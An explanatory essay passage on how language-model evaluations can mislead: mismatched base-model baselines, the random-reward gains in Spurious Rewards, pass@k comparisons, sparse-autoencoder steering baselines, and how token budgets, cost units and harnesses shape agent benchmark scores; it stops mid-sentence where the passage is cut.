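The usual mixed comparison gives the base model five solved examples and the tuned model only instructions. They score 70% and 72%, so tuning appears to add almost nothing. When both models get only instructions, the tuned model leads by 32 points, but much of that lead may come from the base model's failure to answer in the right form. When both get the same examples, the lead is 10 points. The mixed comparison is a fair test of whether five examples can replace tuning, but not of how much ability tuning added. To measure that, the evaluator should compare each model's better score, here 70% and 80%.

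Even those 10 points may come from practice at the task. When Wang and Heckel gave base and tuned maths models equal practice before testing, an average gap of 27 points between them nearly disappeared.

### A minimum set of conditions

A report that includes a base model should have at least these results:

| Condition | What to learn from it |
|---|---|
| Base model, bare question | How often the model answers at all |
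| Base model, examples with random labels, for tasks with fixed labels | How much the format of the examples contributes |
| Base model, five balanced examples with true labels, three random draws | The main score, and how much it depends on the examples |
| Tuned model, instruction only, in its own chat format | How the model does in ordinary use |
| Tuned model, the same three draws of examples | The lead when both models have the same information |

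For multiple-choice tests, the base model also needs to be tested in both the lettered and the cloze format. A claim about the most that a base model can do requires a further test, with either many solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on true labels.

The report should give each score alongside the number of labelled items used for the prompt, the share of responses that hit the token limit, and the share in which the extractor found an answer. Lyu recommends measuring the extractor's success rate on the base model before any further training, and scoring the stored responses again with a second extractor, which requires no new runs.

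For a task with 500 items, the five conditions take nine runs, or 4,500 responses. If a team can do only two runs, it should give both models the same five true-label examples and read a sample of the base model's answers that were marked wrong to see how many are actually wrong.

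## Claimed gains that shrank when the baseline was corrected

If testers score a model too low before training it, the training will seem to add more than it did. Researchers in many fields have made this mistake. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation and found the same faults in areas from computer vision to reinforcement learning. One common fault was comparing a new method with a simple one that nobody had tuned. In information retrieval, one survey found that a non-neural method from 2004 still beat every neural method developed up to 2019.

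The best-known audit concerned recommender systems, which suggest products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and fairly simple methods often beat six of those seven. In audits of metric learning, which trains models to place similar images close together, the best methods differed only marginally once old and new methods had the same network and tuning budget. Many of the apparent gains had come from pairing the newer methods with a stronger image network.

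Liao and colleagues collected papers that criticised evaluations, so their review shows that the problem occurs in many fields but not how common it is. These audits predate current language models, but similar doubts arose in 2025 about research on training language models to reason.

### The starting score in *Spurious Rewards*

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Papers on these methods usually report a benchmark score before and after training.

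In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. Without running any models themselves, they compared each paper's starting scores with those other researchers had published for the same models. Most of the papers' starting scores were much lower than the published ones. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the published score for the untrained one. They suggest various causes, including unsuitable sampling temperatures, answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, and prompts without solved examples.

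In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. This base model from Alibaba scored anywhere from 0% to 69% on MATH500 depending on the prompt format. One of the rewards was random, with each response having a 50% chance of being rewarded whether or not it was correct. After 300 training steps with the random reward, the model's accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

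Both gains were calculated from a baseline of 49.4% for the untrained model. But Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), and two other research teams had also reported about 64%. The next table shows how large each gain would be if the baseline were 64.3% and the final scores stayed the same.

| What training rewarded | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
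|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Responses chosen at random | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 points | −1.1 points |

Every gain falls by the same 14.9 points, so correct rewards still beat random ones by 7.7 points. But the share of the correct-reward gain that random rewards achieve falls from 74% with the lower baseline, which makes them look like a near substitute, to 46% with the higher one.

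The smaller gains in the last column are imprecise. If one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of the 500 questions, a lead of 6.5 points has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points. The result also depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model trained on random rewards scored 65.0% and the one trained on boxed answers scored 71.4%, the reverse of their final order.

Another of the seven papers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes's *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, it reported a rise on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. That would still be a large gain from one problem, so a result can still be interesting after its baseline is corrected.

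### Would a better setup raise both scores?

In the last column of the table, the final scores come from one team's tests and the starting score from another team's, which used a different setup. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the essay. The better setup might add about 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the original gain would be correct.

The essay's three authors agreed that someone should ideally test all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They mainly argued that if different inference settings alone can raise the score, a similar rise after training is poor evidence of better reasoning. A comparison of published scores can establish only the narrower conclusion that the reader suggested and the authors accepted, which is that the papers had given too little evidence for confidence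 in their claims.

To settle the question, someone would have to test both models in both setups:

| | Shao and colleagues' setup | Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Model trained on random rewards | 70.8% | Unknown |

If the missing score is about 86%, the reader is right and the gain is still 21 points. If it is about 71%, the gain is 6.5 points. The choice of setup should not depend on these results. Testing a few more prompts would show whether either setup is unusual.

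Other results suggest that the missing score is closer to 71%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary rewards, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues' model trained on correct answers scored 78.5% in their own setup. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' better setup added 15 points to every model's score, Shao and colleagues' model should score about 93% in it, far above the other three. The four models had different training data, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the better setup mainly raises the untrained model's score.

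Shao and colleagues themselves provide more direct evidence in an appendix. They tested the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Correct | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% |
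| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The low starting score came from the prompt that the model's developer supplies, so it does not suggest carelessness or bad faith. Still, the same model scored about 19 points higher with placeholder text, without any training. Answer format explains only part of the difference, because accuracy among readable answers (the first column divided by the second) also rises, from 63% with the default prompt to 82% with the placeholder text. The placeholder score may be partly luck, since Shao and colleagues found that randomly picked prompts do not always help.

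They also repeated the training with each prompt, then tested with the same prompt. The runs with the default, "Math Problem" and *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompts ended at similar scores, although they had started almost 14 points apart. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, presents this as evidence that the results are robust across prompts. The final scores are, but the gain depends on the prompt, as Chandak and colleagues suspected, because the starting scores differ.

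The follow-up post links to the team's models, so outsiders may now be able to fill in the missing cell. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper. They still report the 21.4-point gain in the abstract, but now warn that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Both groups therefore agree that random rewards did not teach the model new mathematics. The critics differ mainly in stressing that better prompts and settings could have produced much of the same rise.

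### How a random reward can raise a score

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found that one such ability was writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it, and it was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training on random rewards. The untrained model with that opening sentence would have been a good baseline for the training.

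The training algorithm, GRPO, may amplify the habit. It limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, usually to 20% in either direction. A word with probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, but a word with probability 0.85 never reaches its limit of 1.02 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that this lets common habits grow while holding rare ones back, even when rewards are random. When they switched the limits off, random rewards no longer improved the model on average, although some runs still did well by chance.

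Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, but a standard algorithm did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead describes the effect of the limits mainly as a change in how varied the model's outputs are, so the mechanism is still in dispute.

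Memorisation of test questions is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it reproduced none. Qwen had almost certainly seen many MATH500 questions during pretraining, and later training may have made it better at recalling the answers.

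To test this, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They also repeated the MATH500 experiment and found that training mostly raised the model to the score it already reached without the chat template. They conclude that memorisation is the main reason random rewards seemed to work. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the value of correct rewards, because the problems differ from MATH500 in other ways besides being new. For example, writing code may help less with them.

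Both explanations fit the results on other models. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which don't write useful code the way Qwen does and may have memorised less of the benchmark. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, including the one that trains on a single problem. These methods improved Qwen models but often didn't improve the others.

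### Which gains survived a standardised rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many of the models rather than only comparing published scores. They first measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to training. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition problems, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

| What changed | How far scores moved |
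|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points |
| Sampling temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely words | Up to 8 points |
| The computers running the model | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Usually 1 to 2 points, but 4.5 for one model |

Many published gains are smaller than this, and the papers examined used very different settings. One team allowed 3,000 tokens per answer and ran each problem once, while others allowed 32,768 tokens and averaged up to 64 runs.

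For the rerun, Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the temperature and top-p for each model, used the appropriate chat template and ran everything with the same software. They averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The next table shows some of the results, listing the untrained or starting model first in each group.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
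| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| + SimpleRL-Zoo training | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| + LIMR training | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| + Oat-Zero training | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| + Open-RS1 training | 85.1% | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| + DeepScaleR training | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. It raised the model's MATH500 score by 12 to 15 points, which is much more than the random seed could explain and close to the 14.2-point gain from correct rewards that remained after the correction to *Spurious Rewards*. Alibaba's own instruction tuning raised the score more, to 82.9%.

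R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason by training on a much stronger model's answers, and the rerun did not confirm most of the claimed improvements to it. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the rerun found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the exception. It led by 8.3 points on AIME 2024, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points from variation between runs, and it did just as well on the 2025 problems.

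The Qwen model's improvement on AIME 2024 mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to familiar benchmarks. Memorisation may also explain some of the drop, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem, could complete some from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. Each set has 30 problems, so chance differences in difficulty could also contribute.

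Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning gives larger and more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. In their rerun, the OpenThinker model scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it was trained from. But the supervised models learned from worked answers by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, while reinforcement learning used only a check on the final answer. The comparison is useful to someone who can get such worked answers, but it doesn't show which training method is better in itself.

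### Base models with many attempts

All the gains so far were measured as average accuracy on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models with and without reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k on maths, programming and visual reasoning, using the same sampling settings for both sets of models.

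The trained models scored higher with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 points. Their lead shrank with more attempts, and after tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 5%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

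| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer. The untrained model can solve more of the problems if it gets a hundred attempts at each, but the extra solutions are useful only if something can pick them out. A programmer can do this with automatic tests, but a student with a hundred different answers to a maths problem usually has no way to tell which one is right.

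Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more reliably without giving it new ways to reason. To address the objection that a model without this training might reach the right answer by luck, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

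To keep the setup the same, Yue and colleagues gave the untrained models no solved examples and used the prompt from the trained models' own training. This favours the trained models, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained ones often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. The trained models' lead on one attempt is therefore probably overstated. The result with many attempts is stronger evidence, because the untrained models overtook the trained ones despite this disadvantage.

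Hochlehnert and colleagues did not consistently find the same pattern, but they tested only up to ten attempts. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AMC 2023, another maths competition, its 6.1-point lead became a 1.7-point deficit. These results do not contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that untrained models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to get ahead.

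Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a better counterexample. They report that training on correct answers took the model beyond the untrained model's ceiling. But on MATH500 they estimated that ceiling from only 16 attempts, and it might be higher with hundreds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues' for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their result is not evidence of a permanent limit on reinforcement learning.

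### A plain prompt against sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have had a similar surprise with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, some of which seem to match concepts such as a particular bridge or a programming error. Strengthening one of these features while the model writes can steer it towards that concept, but asking the model to write about the concept is much simpler.

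Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *AxBench*, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered the models better than any other method, and fine-tuning came second. In a separate test of detecting concepts in text, one of the best methods subtracted the model's average internal activity on text without the concept from its average on text with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test.

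Later work suggests that the autoencoders had also been tested below their best. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov point out that a feature may respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. When they kept only features that strongly affected the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. A team that adds a simple baseline still has to tune both methods, because the elaborate one can be the one tested far below its best.

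Prompting is the right baseline for claims about steering, but researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts they did not expect. A prompt can steer a model only towards a concept that somebody has thought of, so prompting is the wrong baseline for claims about discovery, and *AxBench* does not show that sparse autoencoders are useless.

### Warning signs

The same signs recur across these cases, and a reader can look for most of them without running a model.

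| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The starting score is well below other people's for the same model | *Spurious Rewards*, at 49.4% against about 64% | The prompt and settings behind each score |
| The gain is about as large as the range between ordinary prompts | 21.4 points from random rewards, 19.4 points between prompts | The untrained model's score with several prompts |
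| A treatment that should do nothing also works | Random rewards | Whether the authors ran such a control |
| The gain appears only in one model family or on old questions | Qwen models, AIME 2024 | A second family and a test written after the model's release |
| The simple alternative is missing or untuned | Recommender systems, steering | A one-sentence prompt, or an older method with proper tuning |

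The third sign is the most informative because, without the random rewards, readers would probably have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct answers. A control like this takes as much computing as the main experiment, but it can reveal a problem that a comparison with the starting model would not.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that training can turn "I don't know" into a confident guess, which raises the score whenever the guess happens to be right. Accuracy alone hides this change, but reporting how often each model declined to answer and how often it was wrong would reveal it.

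The quickest check, which Lyu recommends, is to score stored responses again with a second extractor. On multiple-choice questions outside maths, the choice of extractor changed the reported gain by a median of 15 points. It mattered much less on MATH500 and GSM8K, where both the untrained and the trained models put at least 96% of their readable answers in a box. An unchanged score doesn't rule out a poor prompt, though, because a better prompt might have led the untrained model to answer differently.

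## Setting the compute budget and the harness

The corrected results in the last section mostly concern short maths answers, where a poor prompt or extractor lowered the untrained model's score. An agent on a long task can lose points simply because the tester stopped it too early.

Every agent test has some limit on tokens, turns, time or money. Until late 2025, raising the limit rarely changed the result much, because agents lost track of their work or got stuck well before they reached it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, they ran private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same number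 of points:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, over 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt. A tester who stopped at 2 million would report that the model could hardly do the tasks.

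### Long tasks reach the limit first

A low token budget tends to affect long tasks more than short ones. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of its research, covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions. These figures are too rough for setting a budget, because under strict proportion an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many.

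A fixed token cap allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones partway. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model, however capable, would have failed under a cap of 10 million.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the AISI paper behind much of the July summary, tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. It also reused data from two AISI hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

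All six models used the same simple harness, with three changes from common practice:

- Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.
- When the running conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier steps and continued from the summary, which is called compaction.
- The model could submit an answer and then revise it or try something else, up to 999 times. A separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

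In half of the attempts, the model received feedback from the harness on whether each submission was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The next table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget typically used in published tests to the budget used in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
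|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| FrontierMath (expert maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

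The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. But the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%, and 1.3 points is a large gain for so small an increase. All six models were still improving at the cap.

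The July summary measures gains from 1 million tokens instead. That is below the table's starting point for the two software benchmarks, where performance rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. It is above the table's starting point for Humanity's Last Exam, but the summary still reports a rise of about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens. The 22% is presumably a relative increase, since the paper's whole gain on that benchmark from 64,000 tokens upwards was less than 12 points.

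HealthBench is the exception, as all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has little to check against. McFadyen and colleagues add that the harness may not suit the task, or that the grading model may have stopped detecting improvements. A curve can also flatten for very different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it apparently could get no further, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

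The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are imprecise (± 11.0 and ± 10.4 points), and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The scoring also favours large budgets. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one, so extra tokens allowed more guesses as well as more work on the problem. Scoring only the first or last submission, which is closer to what a user would get, lowered the results on most benchmarks.

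### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens per task can give a model one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million. If a question takes 100,000 tokens and the model answers it correctly 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten attempts. But if a task takes at least 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will all fail.

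McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by reanalysing their attempts at a fixed total budget. The table shows scores for the full budget on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
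| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, splitting a smaller budget ten ways would have lowered the average score. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt even at the full 10 million tokens. Testing with many short attempts may therefore understate the gap between older and newer models.

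Ten attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one, as with pass@k for reasoning models. Feedback during an attempt raises the same issue. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25.2 points when the harness showed whether its answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Testers should therefore provide this feedback only if real users would have it.

### How a common cap affects newer models

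Giving every model the same small budget can be unfair because it tends to limit newer models more. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving.

AISI converts hacking scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated the rate of progress, even though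 every model had the same cap.

These horizons cover only AISI's narrow hacking tasks. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Removing the cap altogether causes the opposite problem, because it ignores cost. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the provider has already processed. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost $40,000 if all were output and $400 if all were cached input. A buyer who would never spend $40,000 on a task learns little from a score that required it, although a well-funded attacker might spend that much.

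### Spending more on a task or attempting larger ones

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why models use more tokens than they used to. A model may spend more on the same task, or it may attempt a larger task that would also have cost more to give to a person. Higher token use alone therefore doesn't show that progress depends on ever larger bills. To tell the two apart, Redwood divides the model's cost by the cost of having a person do the same task.

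Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour. A model that does a one-hour job for $5 and a ten-hour job for $50 costs 5% as much as the engineer on both jobs, so the higher spending reflects a larger job. If it takes $50 for a model to do the one-hour job reliably, the model costs 50% as much as the engineer, and another tenfold increase in spending would make it cost more than the engineer.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from attempting larger tasks at similar relative cost, but its graphs use invented data. In the AISI figures, the budget rose by a factor of 20 and the horizon by a factor of 7, so the budget per hour of human work rose about threefold. Both of Redwood's reasons therefore seem to apply, with larger tasks accounting for more of the increase. This check is rough because the budget is a cap and many attempts use less. The most expensive run with a 50-million-token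 cap in the March tests still cost less than $60, far less than 14 hours of a security expert's time would cost.

Testers could also use Redwood's measure to set a better cap, allowing each task 10% of its human cost instead of a flat $10. If human labor costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task would get $10 and a twenty-hour task $200, so the longer task would no longer run out of budget first.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

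Testers who want to give two models the same budget have to choose a unit. In this invented example, model A levels off early and model B keeps improving:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38% | 28% |
| 2 million | 44% | 36% |
| 4 million | 47% | 44% |
| 8 million | 48% | 52% |
| 16 million | 48% | 60% |

The curves cross between 4 and 8 million tokens. A test capped at 1 million would put A ahead by 10 points, and one capped at 16 million would put B ahead by 12.

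Now suppose A costs $1 per million tokens and processes 100,000 tokens a minute, while B costs $4 per million and processes 400,000 a minute. A's 4-million-token attempt costs $4 and takes 40 minutes. Matching B to it in each unit gives three different results:

| What both models get | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 47% | 44% | A by 3 points |
| $4 | 47% | 28% (1 million tokens) | A by 19 points |
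| 40 minutes | 47% | 60% (16 million tokens) | B by 13 points |

Giving each model the same number of tokens suits a researcher studying how well models use additional steps. But token counts are a poor guide to price, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Spending the same amount of money on each model suits most buyers, though prices change, so the result needs a date. Equal time limits suit someone who is waiting for the answer, but response time depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

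The choice of unit affects real rankings too. Artificial Analysis plots a Pareto frontier of the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models on the frontier for cost per task. When output tokens per task replaced cost, Meta had no models on the frontier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one from outside OpenAI. The two frontiers can differ because a model that uses many tokens can still have a low cost per task if its price per token is low.

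Price per token doesn't determine the cost of a task either. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's price per token was 20% of Astra's, so the rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of the cheaper kinds.

Sometimes the choice of unit doesn't change the ranking. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes, based on simulated response times. If extra time doesn't lower either score, Astra leads by at least 6.9 points at both 40 and 75 minutes. Readers need a full curve of score against budget when the higher-scoring model also used the larger budget.

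### A neutral harness or each developer's own

The harness affects both the score and how much a model can do with a given budget. In a result dated 17 November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 using the provider adapter, the harness with OpenAI's own memory features. Under the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

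The amount of measured progress also depends on the harness. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it, so the newer model gained 0.1 points with the adapter and 7.6 in the standard harness. Only the standard harness can still show a difference between the models, though some of that difference may come from how well they take notes rather than how well they play.

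ARC Prize published costs for the earlier model, shown to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Running the model at lower effort cost more because it needed more moves to finish a game. A $20,000 spending limit would have let all three adapter runs finish but stopped all three standard runs, so giving models the same budget doesn't give them an equal chance if their harnesses differ. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize evidently did not apply that limit here.

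OpenAI wants tests to match real use. It also says it trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps, so a shared harness that discards the reasoning may not be neutral. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

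The case for a neutral harness is that a custom one can account for much of a model's score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. Some of the gain may have come from extra attempts, because Schema reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Comparing Sol in Schema with another model in a plain harness would reveal very little about the two models.

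François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, The Decoder reports. He concedes that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

That rule is sensible for buyers, who get the general settings along with the model. It works less well for research, because it limits what developers may use without ensuring that each model receives similar effort. A small laboratory may have no memory features to add, and its model would then look weaker partly because the laboratory had fewer engineers.

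Testers who can afford it should run every model in both harnesses, using the developer's own to estimate what a customer will get and the neutral one to track progress over several generations. The choice of harness will matter less on some tasks than on others. METR found no sign that its default harnesses held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, but ARC-AGI-3 probably depends unusually heavily on remembering earlier moves.

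### Finding an adequate budget

AISI is still working out how to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as its compute rises. Until there is an agreed method, a tester can use this procedure:

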